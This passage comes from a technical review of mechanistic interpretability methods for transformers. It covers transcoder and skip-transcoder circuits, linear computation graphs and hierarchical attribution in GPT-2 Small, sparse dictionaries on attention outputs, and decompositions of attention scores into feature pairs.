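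Replacing a single layer is also a lenient test. GPT-2 Small performs almost as well when the average output of its layer 8 MLP replaces the real one, possibly because training with dropout left it with backup mechanisms, so even a poor dictionary would do little damage there. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore also replaced all twelve MLPs at once. The loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by nearly half. Keeping the original MLPs in the first and last layers, where the transcoders had the largest errors, brought the loss down to 4.06. Because circuits usually run through several layers, these figures are better evidence of their reliability than the curves are.

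Transcoder features seem about as readable as SAE features. In an informal survey of 30 features from one GPT-2 transcoder, Dunefsky and colleagues found a pattern in all but one. Five were active on a single token regardless of context, four on the forms of a single verb, and the other 20 had more complex patterns. In a blind comparison of 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features, they judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The standard error of the difference is about eight percentage points, more than the observed difference of six.

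### Identifying features without seeing the text

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so if they trace its circuit afterwards, they already know what they hope to find. Dunefsky and colleagues did "blind" case studies to avoid this. They could inspect any weights, including de-embeddings, and measure the edges between features on a prompt, but they could not see the prompt's tokens. They had to guess the feature's meaning from the circuit before checking it against the text.

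In the case they describe most fully, the target was feature 355 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. They picked a prompt on which it had an activation of 11.9 at token 37 and ran the path search. The results came from several positions:

- Token 37 contributed through two layer 0 features whose de-embeddings were semicolons. A layer 6 feature also contributed there, and its largest weights from layer 0 came from the same two features.
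- Token 36 contributed through a feature for years such as 1971 and 1973.
- Token 35 contributed through the layer 6 surname feature.
- Token 31 contributed through a feature for an opening bracket.

A bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon suggest an academic citation, as in "(Hawkins 1971; Burnett 1973)". On a second prompt, the researchers found much the same features, plus a small contribution from a feature for words like "Retrieved" and "Springer". They guessed that feature 355 marks semicolons in citations before looking at the text that activates it. Its strongest activations were on such semicolons, but it also activated more weakly on semicolons in other bracketed phrases, which they had not predicted.

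The paper reports nine such studies, two of which failed. In one failed attempt described in the forum post, the researchers did not work out that a feature represented economic statistics until they saw the examples. Seven successes out of nine is good for people working without the text. But the researchers themselves decided what counted as a correct guess, and the citation feature was easy in one respect, because each of its ingredients is a recognisable kind of token. A feature for irony or for a change of topic would be less visible in the de-embeddings.

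### The greater-than circuit

Dunefsky and colleagues also tried transcoders on the Greater-Than task. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small puts most of its probability on two-digit numbers above 37. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues had traced this behavior to several late MLPs, including the one in layer 10, and to attention heads that bring the first year to the end of the prompt. They worked with whole heads, whole MLPs and some individual neurons.

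With a transcoder in place of the layer 10 MLP, one can compare a feature's input and output directly. The de-embedding shows which starting years activate the feature, and direct logit attribution shows which final years it promotes. A feature that helps with the task should promote final years that are later than the starting years that activate it. Dunefsky and colleagues plotted both quantities for the features whose activations varied most over the prompts, and found some that fit this pattern. No single feature covers the whole century, so the model seems to compare years by combining features that each handle part of the range.

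They then measured how many features the task requires. They kept only the top $k$ features of the layer 10 transcoder, set the rest to zero, and did the same with the top $k$ neurons of the original MLP. The score was the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. When $k$ was small, the features scored higher than the neurons, so they describe what the MLP does in this task more compactly.

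One feature, 5315, made performance worse when it was added to the circuit. The ranking could not have excluded it, because a feature that varies a lot with the starting year may still promote the wrong years. Any ranking that ignores the direction of an effect has this problem. Leaving out feature 5315 improves the score but hides something the transcoder does on these prompts, so the smallest circuit with a good score is not the most accurate picture of the MLP.

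### Skip transcoders

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a plain transcoder spends features on imitating it. In 2025, Paulo and colleagues proposed adding a linear shortcut for this part. The resulting skip transcoder computes

$$\hat{y} = W_d\, \text{ReLU}(W_e\, x + b_e) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_d.$$

Some versions replace the ReLU with a different rule for limiting how many features are active. Training starts with $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and adjusts it along with the other weights. For a model with 768 dimensions, like GPT-2 Small, a transcoder with 24,576 features has about 38 million weights, and the skip matrix adds only 590,000, or about 1.6%.

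According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), the comparison found that plain and skip transcoders had higher average interpretability scores than SAEs. Plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed the MLP's output less well than SAEs did, but the skip connection corrected this without lowering the interpretability scores. The scores favor transcoders more clearly than the rough tie between 41 and 38 features did, while the weaker reconstruction by plain transcoders qualifies the earlier finding that transcoders lose no accuracy.

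For circuits, however, the skip connection introduces a route that passes through no feature in the layer. An earlier feature $i$ now affects a later feature $j$ both through the transcoder's features and through the shortcut, which adds

$$f_i\,\big(e_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i\big).$$

The weight in brackets is still the same for every prompt, apart from normalisation, so the method still works. But if the shortcut does much of the MLP's computation, the graph will show direct connections between distant layers where a reader might hope to see an intermediate step.

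### What a replacement can hide

Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder only approximates the MLP's output, and that circuits built from transcoders inherit the error. In the study of the "caught" feature, the transcoder missed a nuance of the original model's behaviour. Error nodes can account for the difference on a given prompt, but they have no input-invariant weights. Like SAEs, transcoders may also fail to find the features the model uses, if such a set exists.

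Even a transcoder with low error may not compute its output the way the MLP does. *Sparse MLP Distillation* assumes that two MLPs with the same behaviour are probably "doing the same thing", which is plausible but not certain. Suppose an MLP responds to French text, and French text in the training data always contains accented letters. A transcoder could predict the MLP's output perfectly on that data by detecting accents. Its circuit would then be the wrong explanation on every prompt, but the mistake would be visible only on French text without accents. An SAE on the MLP's output avoids this problem only because it does not explain how the MLP computed that output. Testing a transcoder circuit therefore requires going back to the original model and changing the inputs or activations that the circuit identifies as important.

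Attention also limits the method, because the method freezes attention patterns. A circuit can show that a head moved a surname from token 35 to token 37, but not why the head attended to token 35. In the citation example, attending to that token may be a large part of how the model recognises a citation.

The case studies are also few, and all of the detailed ones concern GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Dunefsky and colleagues wondered whether the circuits of larger models would be much denser. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has since used the same kind of transcoder to trace feature circuits in the newer Qwen-3 family, with one transcoder per layer and 163,840 features in each. By then, Ameisen and colleagues had moved to transcoders that span several layers.

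## Linear computation graphs in GPT-2 Small

In May 2024, three weeks after Dunefsky and colleagues posted their method for tracing circuits with transcoders, the group behind the Othello study (Ge and colleagues) published a very similar method and applied it to GPT-2 Small. As in the Othello study, they divide a feature's activation into contributions from earlier features, but they no longer have to freeze the gates of MLP neurons because they replace each MLP with a transcoder. They first called this layer a "skip SAE", then a transcoder in the version for an ICML workshop. Despite its first name, it lacks the linear shortcut of the skip transcoders proposed in 2025.

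### Nodes and edges

Ge and colleagues trained 12 SAEs on the attention outputs and 12 transcoders on the MLPs. Each has 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream. After training, they discarded features that activated extremely rarely, never activated strongly, or had short decoder vectors.

They also corrected for the sparsity penalty, which makes activations too small. If a single feature with a decoder vector of length one should have activation $g$, training minimises $(g - f)^2 + \lambda f$ over the learned activation $f$, giving $f = g - \lambda/2$. In a graph of contributions, this shrinkage would make the edges too small and move the missing part into the error terms. Ge and colleagues therefore kept the encoders fixed and retrained the decoders, along with a scaling factor for each feature, on reconstruction error alone.

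The nodes of the graph are the features active on one prompt. A node $v$ with activation $a_v$ contributes $k_{v,u}\,a_v$ to a later node $u$. If both are MLP features at the same token position, the weight is

$$k_{v,u} = d_v \cdot e_u,$$

leaving normalisation aside. If $u$ is a feature of an attention output at position $i$ and $v$ is at position $j$, the weight passes through the OV circuits of that layer's heads:

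$$k_{v,u} = \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\big(e_u \cdot W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, d_v\big).$$

The weight between MLP features is the same as in the transcoder paper. The two groups seem to have derived it independently, since the preprint by Ge and colleagues doesn't cite the earlier post, and the June paper by Dunefsky and colleagues doesn't cite the preprint.

Dunefsky and colleagues also study the weights by themselves, whereas Ge and colleagues calculate edges for one prompt at a time and acknowledge that their circuits might not generalise. In the transcoder paper, a path goes straight through an attention head from one MLP feature to another, but in the graphs of Ge and colleagues it stops at a feature of the attention output, which can itself be interpretable.

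### Which effects are linear

Ge and colleagues describe their graph as strictly linear, although every dictionary in it contains a ReLU. They argue that one can ignore the features that are inactive on a given prompt. The remaining features all have positive inputs, which a ReLU passes on unchanged. They note that the same trick would work for the MLP's own neurons, but the graph's units would then be hard to interpret.

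A small example shows how far this linearity extends. Leaf A has an activation of 2 and leaf B has an activation of 1. A middle node M receives A with weight 1 and B with weight −0.5. The root receives M with weight 2 and B with weight 1:

$$M = \text{ReLU}(2 - 0.5) = 1.5, \qquad \text{root} = \text{ReLU}(2 \times 1.5 + 1) = 4.$$

The edge from A to M is exact for a change of any size. Removing A, for example, lowers M's input by the predicted 2, from 1.5 to −0.5. Multiplying along the path from A through M to the root gives a predicted drop of $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$, but removing A lowers the root by only 3, from 4 to 1, because M's activation can't fall below 0 and the root still receives 1 from B.

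One-hop effects on a feature's input are therefore linear as long as attention and normalisation stay fixed. Effects over longer paths are linear only while every feature along the path stays active and no inactive feature turns on.

This method is closer to their group's Othello method than Ge and colleagues suggest when they call that one a linear approximation. The contributions in Othello-GPT also add up exactly on a single board, and neither method predicts what happens when a gate opens or closes. The difference is that an edge between transcoder features avoids the hundreds of neuron gates that an edge through an MLP crosses in Othello-GPT.

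For attention and layer normalisation, Ge and colleagues hold the nonlinear part constant, as in the Othello work. They admit that splitting an output this way is trivial unless one also explains how the inputs determine the part held constant, or shows that it hardly varies. They examine the attention patterns in a second step, but have no similar step for the divisor in layer normalisation.

### How close the rewritten model is to GPT-2

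The edges are exact for a rewritten model in which transcoders have replaced the MLPs. How well the edges describe GPT-2 itself depends on how closely the dictionaries approximate it. The layer 0 transcoder explained 94% of the variance in its MLP's output, but the others explained only 73% to 86%. The attention SAEs explained from 69% in layer 3 to 92% in layer 0. Compared with ordinary SAEs trained on the MLP outputs, the transcoders had better reconstruction and sparsity in 8 of the 12 layers.

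Ge and colleagues also measured the language model's loss with one dictionary in place at a time. Their score is

$$s = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

so a transcoder that does no harm scores 100% and one that is no better than ablating the MLP scores 0%. The layer 0 transcoder scored 99.7% and the others 77% to 86%. They give no score for all 24 dictionaries at once, which is the case that matters for a circuit running from the tokens to the logits. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all twelve MLPs with their own transcoders, the loss rose considerably.

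Adding the errors back as extra nodes restores the exact activations on the prompt, but the mismatch remains because the graph gives error nodes no incoming edges. In GPT-2, a transcoder's error is the difference between $\text{MLP}(x)$ and the transcoder's approximation of it, and both depend on $x$. If an early feature affects the output through the part of an MLP that the transcoder misses, the graph attributes this influence to the error node instead of the feature. Marks and colleagues had avoided this problem for node scores by letting gradients pass through each SAE unchanged.

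### The sum over the leaves

A linear graph has a useful bookkeeping property. Define the attribution of a node $v$ to the root $t$ as its activation times the derivative of the root along all the paths between them:

$$\text{attr}_{v,t} = a_v \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}.$$

Ge and colleagues prove that the root's activation equals the sum of the attributions of all the leaves, meaning the nodes without incoming edges:

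$$a_t = \sum_{v\,\in\,\text{leaves}} \text{attr}_{v,t}.$$

The proof is by repeated substitution. Each node that isn't a leaf equals a weighted sum of its predecessors. Substituting these sums into one another, starting at the root, eventually expresses the root in terms of the leaves alone, and the coefficient of each leaf is the derivative of the root with respect to that leaf.

In the example above, the derivative of the root with respect to A is $2 \times 1 = 2$, so A's attribution is $2 \times 2 = 4$. For B, the direct route gives 1 and the route through M gives $2 \times (-0.5) = -1$. These cancel, so B's attribution is 0 even though B affects the root through both routes. The two attributions add up to 4, the root's activation.

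The printed theorem has no bias terms, but the encoders in the graph have biases, since Ge and colleagues removed only the decoder biases to make circuits simpler. They state elsewhere in the paper that a bias contributes its own value, and the attributions add up to the root's value if each bias counts as another leaf. Suppose M also has a bias of −0.5. Then M is 1 and the root is $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$. A and B still have attributions of 4 and 0, and the bias has an attribution of $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$, so the total is 3. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat biases as leaves and get the same kind of sum.

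The theorem makes it possible to evaluate a pruned circuit without running the model again, by adding up the attributions of the leaves still connected to the root and comparing the total with the root's original activation. Ge and colleagues point out that this avoids the backup behaviour that ablations can trigger. However, as with the contributions in Othello-GPT, a node's attribution need not equal the effect of removing it. A's attribution is 4, but removing A lowers the root's activation by only 3.

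### Cutting nodes during the backward pass

The full graph is far too large to read. Based on the averages Ge and colleagues report, about 1,850 features are active at each token position, or some 26,000 for a 14-token sentence. They inspect the contributions by hand in small graphs. For larger ones they use Hierarchical Attribution, which needs one forward and one backward pass.

Ordinary attribution finishes the backward pass and then discards every node whose score is below a threshold. A node's score may therefore include paths through nodes that are later discarded. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a leaf reaches the root only through three middle nodes, each of which carries 0.6 of the root's activation. Attribution keeps the leaf, which scores 1.8, but discards all three middle nodes, leaving the leaf with no connection to the root.

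Hierarchical Attribution makes the cuts on the way back:

1. Give the root a gradient of 1 and go through the other nodes in reverse order, so that every node comes after the nodes it feeds.
2. Compute the node's gradient by adding up, over the nodes it feeds, the edge weight times that node's gradient.
3. Multiply the gradient by the node's activation to get its attribution.
4. If the attribution is below the threshold $\tau$, set the gradient to zero and drop the node. Otherwise keep it.

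A dropped node passes no gradient further back. In the example, the three middle nodes are dropped first, so the leaf receives no gradient and is dropped too.

Ge and colleagues compared the two procedures on 20 indirect object identification prompts at 30 thresholds, measuring how much of the correct name's logit each pruned graph recovered for the number of nodes it kept. Hierarchical Attribution did better throughout. Part of this advantage is built into the method, because ordinary attribution keeps some nodes that have lost their route to the output. The test covers a single task and measures recovery inside the linear graph, so it doesn't show that either procedure finds the nodes GPT-2 itself depends on.

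The procedure can lose an influence that is spread over many weak routes, such as the 1.8 in the example, where ordinary attribution would at least have flagged the leaf. The greedy path search in the transcoder paper has a similar problem. The procedure also removes inhibition, because the threshold is positive and any node with a negative attribution falls below it, however large its effect. If one leaf contributes 5 to the root and another −2, the root is 3, but the pruned graph gives 5. A circuit can therefore appear to recover more of a logit than the model produced.

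### Leaving out the errors

Before this pruning, Ge and colleagues delete all the error terms, which they call uninterpretable leaves, in contrast to token and position embeddings. They do this despite evidence that the errors matter to the model's performance.

Leaving out the error nodes makes the circuits much easier to read, because every route ends at a token or a position and every step is a feature that a person can try to label. A search that included error nodes would probably keep many of them, since a single one often accounts for a fifth or a quarter of the variance in a layer's output, while dozens of features share the rest.

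The drawback is that a reader can't tell how much of the output the circuit could not have explained. By the leaf-sum theorem, this amount is the total attribution of the error leaves, which would take one backward pass to compute. The optional error nodes in the transcoder paper serve this purpose.

Deleting the errors can also leave features in the graph that would be inactive without those errors. Suppose a feature receives 2 from other features, 3 from errors and −4 from its bias, so its activation is 1. Without the errors, its input would be −2 and it would be inactive. It still appears in the graph as active because the activations come from the run that included the errors.

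It is hard to judge how much this matters in GPT-2 Small. Ge and colleagues place their dictionaries on attention and MLP outputs, so they avoid the residual stream errors whose removal did the most damage in the circuits of Marks and colleagues. But removing the other errors also did some damage in those circuits.

### Features that track brackets

The root of a graph can be an intermediate feature instead of a logit. Ge and colleagues also trace what activates such a feature and call the result a local circuit. One of their roots is a feature of the layer 1 attention output that is active inside square brackets, and more strongly when the brackets are nested. They studied it on templates such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4".

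Most of the feature's activation comes from a layer 0 MLP feature for opening brackets. It supplies 104.1% of the activation at a "1", 102.6% at the "2" and 314.2% at the "3". On average, 83.8% of this contribution travels through attention head 1 of layer 1. A layer 0 feature for closing brackets subtracts from the activation through the same head.

The subtraction explains the shares above 100%. At the "3", the inner pair of brackets has already closed. If the feature's activation there were 1, the opening brackets would contribute 3.14, and everything else, mainly the closing bracket, would subtract 2.14. The feature therefore resembles a running count that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one.

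It is probably not an exact count. The head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, but its attention to an opening bracket weakens as the sentence goes on, and nearer brackets contribute more to the feature.

Ge and colleagues found this circuit by inspecting direct contributions, which was practical because the feature is early in the model. Hierarchical Attribution would have dropped the closing brackets because their attributions are negative, leaving a circuit that explains how the feature turns on but not how it turns off.

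### Copying a token that appeared before

Induction is a language model's tendency to continue a repeated sequence. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in the text, the model predicts "B" after the next "A". Earlier researchers had traced this to attention heads in two layers. Ge and colleagues looked for the features involved, using the sentence "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", a feature that promotes single capital letters activates and raises the score of "M".

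Contributions to this feature come mainly from the first "M", and most pass through the OV circuit of head 1 in layer 5. A layer 0 MLP feature for "M" supplies 35.0% of the activation. Seven other features, from the layer 0 attention output and the MLPs of layers 1 and 3, together supply another 33.0%. They represent either the letter "M" or single capital letters in general.

The head therefore copies several overlapping descriptions of the same token, and a graph that kept only the largest contribution would show about a third of the activation. The top eight contributions account for all but 32%, which comes from smaller contributions and the rest of the network. These edges also treat the head's attention to the first "M" as fixed, so explaining why the head attends there requires a separate analysis of the attention scores.

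## Attention layers: output dictionaries, feature pairs and frozen patterns

Fully explaining an attention head requires explaining both what it moves (its OV circuit) and why it attends to one token instead of another (its QK circuit). The 2024 work made much more progress on the OV circuit than on the QK circuit.

Because the two circuits are separate, one head is limited in what it can do. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep", and raises the scores of "mind" and "bay" to produce "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its output depends only on "keep", so it also raises the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in real one-layer models.

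### Attribution through a head with its pattern fixed

The edges through attention in the graphs of Ge and colleagues rely on frozen patterns, a trick that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. For a feature $u$ in a layer's output dictionary, with encoder direction $e_u$, feature $k$ at token $j$ contributes

$$f_{k,j} \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\,\big(e_u \cdot W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, d_k\big)$$

to feature $u$ at token $i$. The term in brackets depends only on the weights, whereas the activation and the pattern depend on the prompt.

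Suppose the source feature has an activation of 4 and two heads connect it to the target. The first has a pattern weight of 0.5 and a bracketed term of 0.6, so it contributes $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. The second has a pattern weight of 0.1 and a bracketed term of −1, so it contributes −0.4, for a total of 0.8. If the first head's pattern weight fell to 0.05 on another prompt, the total would be $0.12 - 0.4 = -0.28$, and the same feature would inhibit the target. An edge between two transcoder features at the same token can't change sign this way, because its weight is a single dot product.

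### Dictionaries on the heads' outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs at a slightly different site from Ge and colleagues. Each head averages the value vectors $W_V x_j$, weighted by its attention pattern, then multiplies the result by $W_O$. Kissane and colleagues concatenated the averages from all the heads in a layer, before the multiplication by $W_O$, and trained the SAE on the resulting vector. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 dimensions, 64 from each of the layer's twelve heads.

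They expected much the same features as at the layer's final output, since only a linear map lies in between. The advantage of the earlier site is that every decoder direction $d_i$ splits into one slice $d_{i,k}$ per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|_2}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|_2}.$$

This share comes from the weights alone. For a given prompt, Kissane and colleagues split the feature's activation by head in the same way, using slices of the encoder direction, and then split each head's part by source token. They call this direct feature attribution. Repeating it on the features of earlier attention layers gives recursive direct feature attribution, which traces a feature back through several layers. Their tool follows only paths from one attention layer to another, because they had no linear way to attribute through the MLPs.

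They inspected 30 random features from each SAE. In GPT-2 Small, they judged 80% interpretable on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. With 30 features, the standard error for one layer is about seven percentage points, so only large differences between layers are informative. In an SAE for a middle layer of Gemma 2B, they judged 66% interpretable. That SAE had 90 features active on average, compared with at most 21 in the GPT-2 SAEs.

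Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, a family peculiar to attention. One of them, in a two-layer model, is active on a word that came before "board" earlier in the text, such as "black" after a mention of "blackboard", and predicts "board" again. In a million tokens, they found 68 places that fit this pattern but did not activate the feature. They checked all 68 and concluded that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because the text pointed more strongly to another repeated token.

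Kissane and colleagues also used the head shares to inspect all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, reading the ten features most closely tied to each. All ten were related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of the heads seem to do more than one job. The estimate relies on people judging what counts as related, but the researchers confirmed one case without SAEs. Head 2 in layer 10 appeared to copy digits and also to complete web addresses, and removing it damaged both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

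### Long and short matches

Models often have several induction heads, and it was unclear why. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 1 and 5. The features tied to head 1 were mostly active where at least two tokens in a row had matched an earlier passage, as when "ABC … AB" leads to "C". This suggested that head 1 specialises in long matches.

Kissane and colleagues tested the idea on random repeated tokens by measuring how much each head attended to the token that induction would predict. When only one token matched, attention was about 0.7 for head 5 but less than 0.3 for head 1. With two or more matching tokens, head 1's attention rose above 0.7. They then took real examples of long matches and replaced a token so that only the last token still matched. Head 1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's was still 0.43. These tests don't use the dictionary, so this is one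 of the better examples of SAE features leading to a finding that doesn't depend on them.

In the "WebM" sentence, both "in" and "Web" match the earlier passage. Most of the contribution came from head 1 of layer 5, as expected from this finding.

### Attention scores as sums over feature pairs

Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from token $i$ to token $j$ is a product of the two residual streams. Decomposing both into features gives

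$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, x_j = \sum_p \sum_q f_{p,i}\, f_{q,j}\,\big(d_p^T W_Q^T W_K\, d_q\big) + \text{terms with biases, positions and errors}.$$

Each term of the double sum belongs to a pair of features, one at the query token (where the head writes) and one at the key token (where it reads). If the two activations are 3 and 2 and the weight is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. The number of pairs is a practical problem, because a single score has about a million even in the small Othello model.

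The largest terms can still be easy to read. One head in the second layer of Othello-GPT attends to the opponent's moves. When He and colleagues decomposed its score for attending from move 14 to move 13, the top terms paired features showing that move 14 was Black's with features showing that move 13 was White's. Both groups included position embeddings, which makes sense because the players alternate. The head seems to compare the colours of the two moves, and He and colleagues describe this pattern as fairly general for the head, unlike their other circuits.

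Ge and colleagues applied the same decomposition to the induction head in the "WebM" sentence. The top pairs had a "Web" feature at the second "Web" and a "Web precedes this" feature at the first "M". The "Web precedes this" feature comes mainly from a layer 2 head that attends to the previous token, and that head relies on layer 0 features that collect positional information. This is a complete explanation of how the model finds the "M", although probably not the only one. A "Web" pair describes a match of one token, and experiments by Kissane and colleagues suggest that one matching token is rarely enough for this head.

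Some important terms in the attention score involve only one feature. For example, Ge and colleagues trace the attention of GPT-2 Small's bracket head mainly to a bias term that combines with the bracket features at the key.

### Why a score does not explain a pattern

The softmax converts scores into attention weights by comparing all the tokens the head could attend to:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{s_{ij'}}}.$$

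Suppose attention is split between two tokens, and the first has a score of 3. The first token gets 88% of the attention if the second scores 1, 50% if it scores 3, and 12% if it scores 5. The feature pairs behind the first token's score are the same in all three cases. He et al. acknowledge that their method explains single scores and not their relative strength.

A large term can even have no effect on the attention pattern. When a query feature combines with a bias on the key side, it adds the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax cancels it. One could avoid this by decomposing the difference between two tokens' scores, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights. But this requires choosing a token to compare against, and a long prompt has hundreds of candidates.

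### One function spread over several heads

*Using Features for Easy Circuit Identification*, a March 2024 note by Batson, Chen and Jones of Olah's team at Anthropic, shows how much an analysis can find using the OV circuit alone. They gave an 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They then scored the features of a layer 9 SAE at "Jordan" by activation times gradient, taking the gradient of the difference between the "basketball" and "golf" logits. One feature scored clearly higher than the rest, and the texts that activated it most contained words like "layup" and "point guard".

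They then multiplied this feature's decoder direction by the OV matrix of each later head and looked at the effect on the same logit difference. Many heads mapped the feature to basketball words, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads mapped a baseball feature to baseball words and a tennis feature to tennis words. Finding this took only one prompt per sport, whereas earlier researchers had assembled about 1,500 athletes' names. The calculation shows what a head would write if it attended to "Jordan", but not why it attends there.

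It also shows many heads doing much the same thing. This could be redundancy, or it could be attention superposition, in which a model spreads each function over several heads so that a layer can hold more functions than it has heads. In January 2024, Olah and colleagues had described a toy model of this. They generated data from five artificial heads, each with its own sparse pattern and OV matrix, and trained a model to reproduce the result with two heads that mixed the five. The five functions were arranged much like the features in earlier toy models of superposition, but only when the OV matrices were sparse. The experiment gave the model the five patterns, so it doesn't show that a transformer could learn to form such mixtures through its own queries and keys.

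He and colleagues then found evidence in a trained model, an Othello feature that two heads produced together. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea with multi-token transcoders in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from 2025. Each feature of such a transcoder reads at one token and writes at others through a learned mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features looked less coherent. They also trained one SAE on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error, which suggests that some attention functions span several layers.

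If attention heads share functions between them, the feature pairs behind one head's attention score can be misleading, because they may describe only part of a function, mixed with parts of others that use the same head.

### What frozen patterns bought and what they cost

Together with transcoders, frozen attention patterns made the 2024 graphs linear. This was a large gain for little work, because nobody had to train anything new for attention.

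When attention patterns are frozen, a feature that acts only through queries or keys gets no edge through the head. In the "WebM" sentence, the "Web precedes this" feature is a main reason the head attends to the "M", but an edge through the OV circuit would show only what the head copied from that position. The graph also mispredicts the effects of some interventions. Removing the "Web precedes this" feature could redirect the head's attention, but the frozen graph would keep the attention pattern fixed.

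*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) argues that sparse feature circuits, transcoder circuits and circuit tracing all treated attention as a constant. This is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who analyzed the attention scores in a second step, but it does fit the attribution graphs of 2025. For a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, such a graph has a strong edge from the "B" among the options to the final "B", but it does not show how the model picks that option, which is the interesting part of the task.

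### Attention in later attribution graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this four months after circuit tracing appeared. They decompose attention scores into feature pairs, as the 2024 studies had done, and also work out which heads carry each edge. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and decoder directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, the part that head $h$ carries is

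$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^T\, W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\, v_s\big)\, A^{(h)}_{ij},$$

where $j$ is the source token and $i$ the target token.

Restricting edges to neighbouring layers limits the number of paths between features. When transcoder features are several layers apart, information can pass through any head in each layer or skip the layer, so five layers of twelve heads give $13^5$, or about 370,000, paths. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting SAEs on the residual stream after every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer of heads. They had also tried dictionaries for the attention layers themselves, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph. With residual-stream SAEs, however, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, a problem that transcoders had solved.

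Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copy the name attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only in the keys of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns are not frozen, much as McGrath and colleagues had found when they replaced whole attention layers.

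In the multiple-choice example, the important heads respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. These heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues supported this account by weakening the feature on B and adding it to the other options. They could only partly explain how the model identifies B as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

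The most surprising case was a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found one set of heads that attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another that attends to it when the colour doesn't. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". An OV-only graph would show edges from "banana" whether or not the colour fit, with no clear reason for the different answers.

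The softmax problem remains. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs for every token, including negative pairs, but they have no automatic way to find which competing tokens matter. They label heads by their role on one prompt and don't expect that role to hold on every prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating single heads, modelled on the displays researchers use to see what activates a feature across a large dataset.

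### Replacing the attention layer

Another approach is to train an interpretable replacement for the attention layer, as transcoders do for MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer to imitate an original one and got some interpretable heads, but ran into training difficulties. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose group also did the Othello study, had more success with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which they introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. A Lorsa layer has thousands of heads, each of which reads one direction at the source token and writes one direction at the destination. Only the most active heads at each token contribute to the output.

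About 6,000 Lorsa heads were trained for each 12-head layer of Pythia-160M, with 64 active per token, and about 32,000 for each 32-head layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 128 active. In 24 tests across Pythia's layers, Lorsa heads had better automatic interpretability scores than SAE features in 6, worse scores in 3, and about the same in 15. About 25% of the Lorsa heads corresponded to functions spread over several original heads, which is further evidence for attention superposition.

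Lorsa heads can be fine-grained units. When Llama is given "36+62=", three of them bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, another for numbers ending in 4 to 6, and the third for numbers ending in 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Another three heads do the same for 62.

Lorsa separates queries and keys less fully. Performance dropped when He and colleagues gave each head a simpler QK circuit, so they let groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK circuit of the original size. That leaves 96 independent QK circuits per layer in Pythia, which makes it doubtful that each head can be understood by itself. Most of the trained heads were inactive. The attempt to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers through their queries or keys failed.

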